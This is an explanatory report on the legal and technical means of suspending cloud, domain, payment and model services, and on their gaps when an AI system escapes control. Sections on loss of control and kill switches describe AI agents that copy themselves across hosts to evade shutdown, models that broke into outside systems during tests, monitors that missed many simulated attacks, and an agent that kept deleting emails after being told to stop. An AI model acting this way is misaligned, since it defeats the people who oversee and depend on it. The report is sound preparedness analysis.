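# Legal powers to suspend digital services in an emergency, and their gaps for an AI emergency

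## What does it take to cut off a digital service lawfully?

A cutoff is any act, whoever orders it, that ends or suspends a party's use of a digital service such as cloud computing, domain names, online payments or access to AI models. The companies that supply these services (providers) routinely cut customers off, often over unpaid bills, spam or fraud. Courts, sanctions and export-control authorities, regulators and ministers can also order cutoffs, each under their own laws and conditions. Legislators wrote most of those laws with fraudsters or hostile governments in mind. Researchers and officials now ask whether the same laws would work against an AI system that is doing serious harm and that nobody can or will switch off.

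### What a running AI system depends on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks by itself using software tools. Its parts come from several suppliers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) lists the model, the application developer's adjustments to it, the outside tools and the stored memory, and notes that a single party rarely controls them all. The agent also depends on the machines, cables and accounts that any online business needs.

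An agent gets access to its model from the developer, or from a hosting company that runs the model on its own machines and answers requests over the internet. If that access stops, the agent's other software may keep running, but nothing decides its next step. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the most capable agents depend on a hosted model. The hosting company logs every request against an account, even where the customer controls everything else. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and no supplier can withdraw it.

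Customers can rent computing from cloud companies, or lease space and power for servers in colocation data centres. When the cloud company closes the account or the data centre ends the lease, the programs on those machines stop, but copies elsewhere keep running.

Internet service providers and the larger carriers behind them supply the network connection. Without it, a data centre's machines can still compute but can't communicate with anyone outside. A big data centre has many connections, and Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that disconnecting one completely means reaching many private parties, and that any connection left in place would cause problems.

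A domain name is the text address that leads a browser to a server. Registrars sell the names, and a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com. Suspending a name makes its website and email unreachable, according to the registrar NameSilo. It does not change the server, because neither the registrar nor the registry can alter files there, as ShadowMap's *A domain takedown service files where the registration lives* explains. Suspension would hardly affect an AI agent that does not need a public address.

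Banks, card processors and issuers of digital currency handle payments. An agent cut off from them cannot collect money or pay for more computing, but the effect is slow because it depends on when bills fall due. Agents already have more than one way to pay. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes how agents on Agentverse, a platform for running them, can pay each other through the card processor Stripe, in a dollar-backed digital coin or in the platform's own blockchain tokens. Stripe can close an account, but a blockchain token transfer may not go through any comparable company.

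Utilities and grid operators supply the electricity. If it stops, the hardware stops too, unless the building has its own supply, as many data centres do. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

These layers differ a good deal in precision. Closing one model account affects one customer, while cutting the power to a shared building stops every tenant's systems, perhaps including a hospital's records system along with the dangerous program. Colgan and colleagues therefore make cutting electricity the last of six steps, which begin with monitoring and withdrawing passwords. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adds factories and robots to the list of dependencies, since an AI system would need them to sustain itself at global scale. Those matter only in scenarios far more extreme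 than the ones most existing laws could address.

### Right, power and ability

Discussions of an AI "kill switch" often fail to distinguish between a provider's right to stop a service, a state's power to make the provider stop it, and anyone's technical ability to stop it.

A provider's right to cut off a customer comes mostly from its contract. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide for businesses, quotes Anthropic's standard terms for its Claude models. Anthropic may suspend a customer if the law prohibits the service or if supplying it would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Such a clause permits a cutoff but doesn't require one, which leaves the provider a lot of discretion. For example, when a California official asked the Canadian registrar easyDNS (2012) to take down a domain, the company replied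 that it would need a court order from Ontario, its home jurisdiction, because the domain was neither abusing the network nor threatening the stability of the internet.

A state with the legal power to suspend a service can compel the provider to comply. That power comes from a statute or a court's authority, and a provider that ignores it risks a penalty. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable two of its models for every user. These powers exist only where someone has enacted them. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis.

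Whether a provider is able to cut off a service depends on engineering, not on statute. Stopping a cloud service is fairly simple, because the provider can disconnect the user or shut down the machines. NEPIC's guide explains that software on a customer's own equipment is harder to stop, because the provider needs remote access that the customer has not disabled. Colgan and colleagues describe a plausible case in which a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but the developer has no control over the finished agent or its hardware. The developer might therefore be entitled to end the licence but unable to stop the agent.

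Companies are improving their means of stopping the AI systems they run themselves. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has staff pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a switch that halts a single request, one agent or an entire company account and blocks the credentials an agent relies on. Both controls work only if somebody notices the danger. When Anthropic ran ten trials of its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, the monitors caught only eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 in every trial. The test accompanied Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, so the figures may have improved. Axios also points out that a strong AI system runs across many computers, so there is no single machine to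 shut off.

A lawful and effective cutoff requires the ability to cut off the service and either the right or the power to do so. These often belong to different people, who may never have dealt with one another before the emergency.

### Five questions about any power

Legal powers to order a cutoff look very different on paper, but five questions make them comparable. Who may use the power? What facts must that person show (what lawyers call the trigger)? How long does it take from the request until the service stops? Whom does the order bind, and in which territories (its reach)? Who can review the decision, before or after it takes effect?

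An ordinary fraud case shows how the requirements for lawfully cutting off a service work together. In late 2025, US authorities seized tickmilleas.com, a website that drew people into fake cryptocurrency investments. Investigators linked it to a scam compound called Tai Chang.

Only the government can ask for a seizure warrant of this kind. A defrauded investor, or a bank whose name the criminals had used, would have to sue. American Banker's *Feds seize website used in massive crypto scheme* reports that the federal district court in Washington issued the warrant. Choosing the right court or procedure can decide the outcome. BCLP's *The juge des référés lacks jurisdiction* (2024) describes a request to a Paris judge for an urgent order against the host of a site impersonating a bank. The judge dismissed the request without considering the fraud, because a 2021 amendment had removed such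 requests against hosting companies from that urgent procedure.

A US seizure warrant requires probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the property is tied to a crime and subject to forfeiture. Agents set out their evidence in a sworn statement. In the Tai Chang case, according to the Justice Department, agents described in that statement how the site directed visitors to download mobile apps connected with the scam.

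The criminals had registered the domain in early November 2025, and when the department announced the seizure, the FBI had already found several people who had lost money through the site in the previous month. That is quick for a federal warrant but slow compared with what a willing provider can do. Netcraft, a company that asks registrars and hosts to remove fraudulent sites, reports its own median takedown time of 33 minutes for sites that steal passwords on the page for its *threat detection and takedown platform*. It sends three quarters of its requests through direct channels to providers that already trust it, so an unknown official calling an unfamiliar company at night should expect a longer wait.

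The warrant's reach was narrow. It directed Verisign, the registry for .com, to send visitors to a police notice instead of the scam. It did not bind Google or Apple, whose stores carried the applications, but the FBI notified both companies and several of the applications were taken down voluntarily. Redirecting the domain name also did not erase anything on the criminals' server. In a separate case of bank-account theft, the Justice Department seized the database of stolen passwords as well as the domain web3adspanels.org.

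A judge examined the evidence before signing, but heard only the government's side. After a seizure, the domain's owner can contest the forfeiture in court by filing a claim under oath, though a fraudster has good reason not to. If the registrar had suspended the domain under its own terms, no judge would have examined the case first, and a wrongly accused owner would have had to complain to the company or sue it.

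### Loss of control

Loss of control means a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. This definition follows *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The study limits the term to general-purpose AI and adds that the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic.

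Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. The definition in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not mention catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus in the literature and proposed degrees of loss, from a "deviation" that people can contain fairly easily, through a "bounded" loss that they can contain at great cost, to a "strict" loss that ends in human extinction.

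These differences matter in law because a statute's definition can determine when officials may act. If an official had to prove that recovery was already extremely costly, they could act only once acting had become hard. The EU wording would allow an earlier order but would also cover some lesser malfunctions. RAND's wording falls somewhere between, and even there Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

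The likelihood of such an event is disputed. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 experimental studies and judged the overall case "weakly plausible". That label describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The evidence they reviewed covers systems only up to mid-2025. Since then, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside companies' systems during security tests.

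Misuse is a different problem because a person directs the harm. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage against roughly thirty targets. The AI system did what its user wanted. In an ordinary failure, nobody intends the harm, but the system has an owner who can be reached. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI agent used by Summer Yue, a Meta employee whose job is to make such agents behave, began deleting Yue's emails in bulk and ignored repeated instructions to stop. Fortune treats the episode as evidence of rogue AI, but it falls well short on RAND's definition because Yue noticed, shut the agent off and lost only some email.

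Colgan and colleagues observe that in both misuse and ordinary failure, there is an owner whom an authority can order to act. Finding that owner may take time, because the victim of an agent sees hostile traffic, the model's host sees requests from an account, and neither can easily connect the two. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it and asking the host to search its logs for that phrase. This would help find a hidden owner, but it would help less when many agents, each with an owner, interact too fast for anyone to supervise, which Gruetzemacher classes as accidental loss of control. Even if every owner could obey an order, they might not know which agent to stop.

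Most existing powers assume a service has an owner, because legal orders work through consequences for people and companies. A court can fine or jail someone who disobeys, and a regulator can fine a firm or bar it from a market, but a program has no bank account in its own name and no licence to lose. Likewise, under Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction binds the parties, their staff and agents (meaning people or companies, not software), and others who knowingly act in concert with them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes current doctrine as tracing harm back to a principal who bears the obligations, and leaves open what the law should do with an AI agent that has outlived its principal or become detached from it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues,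 2025) gives the example of a system that earns enough to pay its own server bills and keeps running for years after its owner has died.

The law can proceed against a thing instead of a person. Leibo and colleagues point to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and sell it to pay a claim. The seizure of tickmilleas.com worked on a similar principle, and the authorities needed Verisign's cooperation but not the scammers'. A ship is in only one harbour at a time, where an officer can board it, but software can run as copies in many data centres, and somebody has to find each copy and serve an order on whoever operates it.

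## When may a provider cut off a customer on its own authority?

A company that already hosts one of those copies does not have to wait for an order, because its contract with the customer almost always lets it suspend or end the service. Either step is a terms-of-service termination. ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' terms, reports in *Unilateral Suspension Right* that 250 of the 343 platforms it covers have a clause of this general type. That count includes even mild clauses, such as a right to cancel a membership with reasonable notice. The large cloud and AI companies keep much stronger rights.

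### What the contracts allow

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has very broad contractual power to suspend customers. Under the June 2026 version of its customer agreement, it may suspend all or part of a service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, or could harm other customers' systems, expose anyone to liability or be fraudulent. Several of these grounds allow AWS to act before any damage occurs.

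The agreement also makes the customer responsible for almost everything that happens under its account, whether or not the customer authorised it. This clause was presumably written for stolen passwords, but it also suits AI agents. AWS would not have to work out whether anyone intended the agent's behaviour or whether its owner was still alive.

Under Google Cloud's April 2026 terms, if a customer violates the acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, Google asks for a correction and may suspend the service if the customer doesn't make one within 24 hours. That is a long time to leave a dangerous program running. But the next clause lets Google suspend immediately to protect its own infrastructure or other customers, to comply with the law, or when a customer breaches a separate list of restrictions. One of those restrictions forbids using the service in violation of the acceptable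 use policy. Read literally, the terms let Google skip the 24 hours for any violation of the policy, although a customer could object that this reading makes the 24-hour clause pointless.

Google has since widened its rights. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a September change that lets Google terminate immediately when it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach cannot be cured. In October, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, Google extended its restrictions to the use of AI agents, including for high-risk activities. A suspension at Google stops log-ins and, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, also shuts down existing workloads.

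Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, dated June 2025, allow the company to suspend a business customer over an attack on Anthropic's services, a breach of its usage policy, or the legal and cost grounds that NEPIC quoted. Anthropic may also suspend customers when one of its own suppliers cuts it off. If a cloud company stopped serving an AI developer with terms like these, the developer could suspend all its customers without breaching their contracts.

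| | AWS | Google Cloud | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of suspension | At the moment of suspension | 24 hours to correct a violation, or none on several grounds | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, with no fixed period |
| Termination without any breach | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | 12 months' fees, and nothing for losses from a suspension |
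| Data after termination | AWS keeps it for 30 days, but makes no such promise after terminating for cause | Access ends unless the contract provides otherwise | No retention period in the main terms |

In an emergency, suspension matters much more than termination, because it takes effect at once and the provider can lift it if it made a mistake. The data terms matter afterwards. AWS's 30-day promise does not apply when it terminates a customer for cause, which is when investigators would most want the agent's logs and files. The clause does not require AWS to delete or keep them.

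Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, has even more freedom over customers who sign up online. ConductAtlas, in a machine-written analysis, says Cloudflare can close these customers' accounts without cause or notice, and suggests that businesses consider negotiating an enterprise contract with a notice period. ConductAtlas' *Cloudflare Terms of Use* puts the liability cap at the usual 12 months of fees. For users of its app, Cloudflare's *Application Terms of Service* let the company treat a complaint as evidence of a violation and close the account without notice. However, if Cloudflare cuts off a customer, the customer's own server keeps running, and other companies sell similar protection.

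### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft cut off part of a national military, and took much longer to do so than its contract required. Its February 2025 terms required it to give reasonable notice before suspending a customer for forbidden use, unless it believed it had to act immediately. They also limited any suspension to what was reasonably necessary.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Israel's military spy agency, Unit 8200, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft (2025) had already announced in May that it had reviewed the military's use of its technology, interviewed dozens of employees, and found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. The Guardian's allegations were more precise, and on 15 August Microsoft opened a second review, led by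 the law firm Covington & Burling.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. This was 41 days after the review began and 50 days after the article. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. Smith wrote that the company's work protecting Israel's cybersecurity would continue. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the ministry still receives software, cloud and AI services, including translation.

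Rights groups thought this was not enough. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) records their request that Microsoft re-examine every contract with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributes to abuses.

Most of the delay came from finding out what the customer was doing. Microsoft does not open customers' files in this kind of investigation, so the reviewers worked from financial records, internal documents and messages. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft could see even less outside Azure. It explained in its May statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own machines, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

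Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, before Microsoft cut off its access, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's follow-up. The article puts the collection at as much as 8,000 terabytes and cites intelligence sources who said that the unit planned to put it on AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli press reports in which unnamed military officials said that they had backed up the data and that the cutoff did not damage the military's capabilities. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but their account is consistent with the reported early transfer. The unit probably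 lost some useful tools but kept the recordings.

This case is a better guide to what happens when the evidence is ambiguous and the customer is powerful than to how fast a cloud company could stop an obvious cyberattack, which would show up in its own network traffic. Microsoft discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use was legitimate. That is fair to a customer who might be innocent, but it would be risky with an AI system that could read the correspondence and copy itself elsewhere.

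The inquiry ended in June 2026 with its findings unchanged (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Microsoft promised closer review before it signs national-security contracts and gave employees an anonymous channel for concerns about how customers use its technology. These changes may reveal misuse earlier, but none sets a deadline for acting on it.

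### Legal protection for a provider that acts

A provider that suspends the wrong customer faces fairly little risk from a claim for damages. The AWS, Google and Anthropic contracts all exclude lost profits and cap other damages. AWS customers must also cover the company's costs if a third party sues over their use of the service. Courts take suspension clauses seriously, as a federal judge in Seattle did in 2021 when refusing to make AWS restore the social network Parler. But the AWS and Google caps do not apply where the law forbids them, and Google's does not cover fraud by Google. Google and Anthropic customers can also still ask a court to order the service restored.

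Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives US providers a second defence. It shields an online service from civil liability when it voluntarily and in good faith restricts access to material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. But in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover a rival's software that a company blocks for anticompetitive reasons.

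It is unclear how far Section 230 protects a provider that cuts off a dangerous AI agent. Congress wrote the provision with offensive content in mind, and a cloud company that stops an agent from breaking into computers is restricting conduct more than material. The company could argue that the agent's code or output is the objectionable material. The contract is the safer defence because AWS's terms explicitly mention security risks, which Section 230 does not.

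### Reasons and appeals

A customer who loses service by mistake may struggle to get it back. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes a company that lost more than 60 accounts in April 2026. The company complained publicly that Anthropic had given no explanation and that the only way to appeal was through an online form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the cutoff appears to have been a false alarm, probably raised by an automated system.

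European law gives some customers more than that. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires online marketplaces, app stores and similar services to give a business the reasons for a suspension by the time it takes effect. Before ending the service, they must give 30 days' notice, with exceptions for repeated violations and for laws that require faster action. It seems doubtful that the regulation applies to Cloudflare, because it covers services that help businesses strike deals with consumers, and a network provider does not normally do this. ConductAtlas suggests that it might apply. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal the regulation as part of a simplification of digital law, so anyone relying on it should check that it is still in force.

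Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, matters more for cloud companies. It applies to hosting services, which include cloud computing according to the Act's preamble. A host that suspends a customer because the customer's content is illegal or breaks the host's terms must give the customer a statement of reasons. The statement must set out the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. The host can send it when the suspension takes effect, so Article 17 does not delay an urgent cutoff.

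Article 20 adds a right of appeal, but only against online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public. It exempts the smallest platforms and does not cover ordinary cloud hosts. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not let software alone decide them. A company that runs an AI model for customers may fall outside both articles, because it is unclear whether such a service counts as hosting.

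### Should the decision stay with providers?

Speed is the best argument for leaving the power to cut off customers with providers. A provider that sees an attack coming from one of its accounts can act within minutes on a reasonable belief, without gathering sworn evidence or finding a judge. It can also cut the customer off worldwide. A US court might struggle to bind a data centre in another country, but a cloud company with data centres in both countries can close the customer's account in both.

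Berger argues instead that a company's independence matters, because governments rarely restrain their own security agencies and courts tend to defer to them in wartime. A company that refuses to supply a surveillance programme may therefore be the only effective check. This argument partly applies to AI emergencies, since a government might itself be running the dangerous system or benefiting from it. Smith made a more modest case for Microsoft, writing that the company is not a government and, like any company, decides what to sell and to whom.

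But a provider may also choose not to cut a customer off. Google's contract expressly gives third parties no rights, so the victim of an attack could not use it to make Google act. A provider that suspends a large customer loses revenue and risks a lawsuit, while it may lose little by waiting if the harm falls on others. AWS may terminate a customer immediately to comply with a government request, even without a legal order, but it may also refuse.

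Berger also worries that companies could cut off lawful and justified programmes. If Microsoft objects to mass surveillance on Azure, Berger asks, should it also worry about a government's use of Word or Excel? If cutoffs are unpredictable, security agencies might avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. Berger suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions, but warns that hasty limits could do harm. An easier first step would be for each company to publish a policy on what it will and will not cut off.

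Even a provider that wants to help can see only part of the problem. AWS promises not to look at customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law. Google reserves broader rights to investigate, including by reviewing a customer's applications and data, and runs automated checks for abuse of its AI services. Neither can see what a customer is doing on the other's cloud. A customer suspended by one provider can move to another, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do with thousands of terabytes of data. An AI agent that needed only a few rented machines could move more easily, if it could pay and pass the sign-up checks.

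It therefore makes sense to let providers act first, but it would be unwise to rely on them alone, especially when the provider and the customer are the same company. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their security tests, for example, there was no customer contract to suspend. If a developer in that position did not stop its own model, the next contract that could be suspended would be the one with its computing supplier, which would have to decide whether to cut off what might be one of its largest customers.

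## How quickly can a US court order a takedown?

If the computing supplier refused to act, a court could order it to. US federal judges have granted takedown orders within a day of the request. Preparing the request usually takes longer, as investigators trace the servers and domains, identify the companies that control them and gather sworn evidence. Most experience with these orders comes from cases involving botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, and other malicious software (malware).

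### Suing an unknown defendant

A company harmed by malware can sue the people behind it without knowing who they are. Microsoft did this in May 2025 over Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords, card details and cryptocurrency wallets. Its main developer, who is based in Russia and goes by "Shamel", had been selling it to other criminals since at least 2022. Microsoft found more than 394,000 infected Windows computers between 16 March and 16 May, according to its *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025).

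The case begins with a complaint, which sets out what the defendants allegedly did and which laws they allegedly broke. Microsoft filed its complaint on 13 May in a federal court in Georgia. Plaintiffs can call unidentified defendants "John Doe" and add real names later. They often sue under several laws. In an earlier case against two John Does, Microsoft sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US hacking law), trademark law and the common law of trespass, according to the order in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020).

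A public complaint would warn the defendants, who could move their servers before a judge ruled. Plaintiffs therefore ask the court to seal the case for a while and grant a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing. The order is ex parte if the judge hears only from the plaintiffs.

Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows an ex parte order on two conditions. Sworn facts must clearly show that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the judge can hear the other side. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to notify the defendants and explain why the court should not require notice. The order lasts at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it for the same period if there is good cause. *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* also requires a private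 applicant to put up security in case the order wrongly harms someone, but exempts the federal government.

A judge can do all this by the day after the complaint is filed. In a more recent malware case, Microsoft filed its complaint and its request for secrecy in Miami on 10 June 2026, according to its public notice to the defendants, *Amadey-StealC* (2026). The next day, the court sealed the case, granted the restraining order and allowed Microsoft to notify the five unidentified defendants electronically.

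The plaintiff then serves the order on the registries, registrars and hosts that can carry it out. In the Lumma case, the restraining order required third parties to give Microsoft control of the suspect domains they owned or operated, according to *The Lumma Seizure* (2025), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Microsoft seized about 2,300 domains or had other companies suspend or block them. It redirected more than 1,300 to its own servers, so that infected computers contacted Microsoft instead of the thieves. Those 1,300 include 300 that police acted on with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Microsoft announced the operation on 21 May, eight days after filing.

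Companies may have days to comply with a court order, and a program that can copy itself could spread in that time. In the 2020 case, the judge gave US registries five business days to unlock the domains and hand them over, according to Law360's *Microsoft Sues To Block 'COVID-19 Themed' Phishing Scheme*.

A host also may not have to obey the order. Rule 65 binds outsiders only if they knowingly act in concert with the defendants, and a host that knew nothing of its customer's crimes can fairly argue that it did not. Some judges avoid the problem by asking hosts for help. In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. The court barred the operators from running it "anywhere in the world", but only allowed Google to serve the order on hosts with a request to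 use their best efforts to block traffic and suspend services. Other judges give companies direct orders. In May 2026, at Microsoft's request, a court ordered the registrar GoDaddy and the host Cloudzy to keep a domain out of the defendants' control, according to internetcases (2026), a legal blog.

To keep the restrictions after the restraining order expires, the plaintiff needs a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the court decides the case. The court can grant one only after the defendants have had notice. In the Google case, the judge considered whether Google would suffer irreparable harm, whether it was likely to win (or had at least raised a substantial question), which side would suffer more from the decision, and where the public interest lay. The judge had extended the restraining order to 27 June 2025, the full 28 days, to leave time for this stage. In the Miami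 case, Microsoft published its notice on 24 June. The court modified the restraining order the next day, the last of its first 14 days, and granted the injunction on 7 July.

Defendants can ask the judge to lift an ex parte order on two days' notice. This could be a valuable protection for an innocent business, but a malware seller would have to come forward to use it.

### What prosecutors can ask for

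At the same time, the government used two warrants to seize five domains where Lumma's customers logged in, according to the Justice Department. Agents seized two of the domains on 19 May. On 20 May Lumma's administrators told customers about three replacements, and agents seized those on 21 May. The government could respond this quickly presumably because it had already gathered most of its evidence and only needed to add the new addresses.

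Under *Rule 41* of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge must issue a warrant if there is probable cause to seize evidence of a crime, illegally possessed items, or property used or intended for use in a crime. The rule defines property to include information, so agents can seize data as well as machines. They can apply for a warrant by telephone, even one to act at night, and must carry it out within 14 days.

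A warrant lets the government take property, while forfeiture makes the government its owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), a briefing for US lawmakers, distinguishes criminal forfeiture, which follows a conviction, from civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property. Prosecutors do not have to wait for a conviction before seizing property they hope to have forfeited. In 2018, for example, they used the criminal forfeiture laws to get a warrant to seize a domain used to control a botnet.

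Prosecutors can also ask for injunctions under two federal statutes. *Injunctions against fraud* (18 U.S.C. § 1345) applies when "a person" is committing or about to commit certain frauds, banking offences or health-care offences. The judge may take whatever action is warranted to prevent "a continuing and substantial injury". *Injunction against illegal interception* (18 U.S.C. § 2521) covers felony wiretapping. In 2014 the Justice Department used both statutes against Gameover Zeus, a botnet that had cost American victims more than $100 million. The court ordered domain registries to block the botnet's addresses and redirect its traffic to a substitute server.

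Neither statute covers hacking as such. Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, wrote in *Assuring Authority for Courts to Shut Down Botnets* that criminals could use a botnet to steal company secrets or flood websites with traffic without committing fraud or wiretapping. The department wanted injunctions against hacking that affected at least 100 computers. Two bills introduced in the 2021–22 Congress contained similar provisions, but section 1345 still did not list hacking in April 2026. Google could get an injunction against the BadBox botnet under the hacking law, but prosecutors would have to find fraud or wiretapping to use their own injunction statutes against it.

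### Sending commands to infected computers

Taking a criminal's domains does not always stop the malware. Coreflood, which recorded keystrokes to steal banking passwords, would keep running and collecting data on infected computers even if its control servers stopped responding. In April 2011 the government sued 13 John Does, seized five of those servers and 29 domains, and obtained a restraining order that let it run replacement servers. Coreflood regularly checked its servers for instructions, so the government could use the replacements to send a command to stop, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. The command stopped the malware only temporarily, and owners of infected computers could opt out. The botnet still shrank by nearly 90 percent in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law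 Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*, partly because victims removed the malware after the FBI and internet providers told them about it.

Prosecutors now often use remote-search warrants for this work. Judges could once issue warrants mainly for property in their own districts, and the Justice Department complained that a large botnet might require 94 simultaneous warrants, one for each federal district. A 2016 amendment, Rule 41(b)(6), lets one judge authorise remote access to computers in other districts if someone has used technology to hide the location of the computer or data, or if investigators are looking into a hacking offence that has damaged computers in at least five districts.

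The FBI used the five-district rule against PlugX, malware that let hackers search and steal files. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* attributes this version to a group paid by the Chinese government. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which could be sent from a server that French police had taken control of. The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect other files. A judge approved the first warrant on 28 August 2024. An infected computer could receive the command only when it contacted the server, so the FBI kept renewing the warrant as more computers made contact.

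By the time the ninth and last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. The warrants treated deleting the malware as a way of seizing it. They did not allow the FBI to copy the owners' files.

Botnets without a central server need another method. The computers in the Kelihos botnet passed instructions to one another, so there was no single machine to seize. In April 2017 the government applied for an ex parte order under sections 1345 and 2521, according to the Justice Department's filing in *U.S. v. Levashov* (2017). It also obtained remote-search warrants. It then sent the infected computers false routing information until they communicated only with an FBI server. This worked because Kelihos accepted new routing information without properly checking its source.

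### Where the time goes

The Miami judge took a day, but the FBI could not have requested the first PlugX warrant that quickly. Sekoia, a French security company, discovered the control server in September 2023, and French police had taken it over by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The first US warrant came about 11 months after the discovery, and the deletions took another four months.

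Other operations also needed a lot of technical work. In April 2026 the FBI sent commands to routers in American homes and offices that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. According to the Justice Department, the government first tested the commands extensively on the affected models. A mistake could have cut off thousands of innocent people's internet connections. Sality, another botnet without a central server, had been infecting computers since 2003. In September 2026 US authorities announced that they had seized its domains in an operation involving three European countries and the security company CrowdStrike, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. I would not read those 23 years as a measure of how long such an operation takes, since nobody was preparing it for most of that time.

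A court would move faster in an emergency than in these cases. If an AI agent were attacking a hospital from one server at a known US host, an investigator could swear to the facts by telephone and a judge could probably sign a warrant within hours. Prosecutors could also draft standard papers in advance. These measures would not help much if copies of the AI were running at dozens of hosts under different account names, because investigators would still have to find them. Investigators would also have to decide whether to stop the known copies immediately or wait until they could stop all of them together. Acting early limits the immediate damage but may prompt the remaining copies to move.

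### Making another company help

A host or developer may have to do more than close an account. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". Google relied on it alongside Rule 65 in the BadBox case. The Act only helps a court carry out a decision it already has the power to make, so an applicant still needs a valid lawsuit or warrant.

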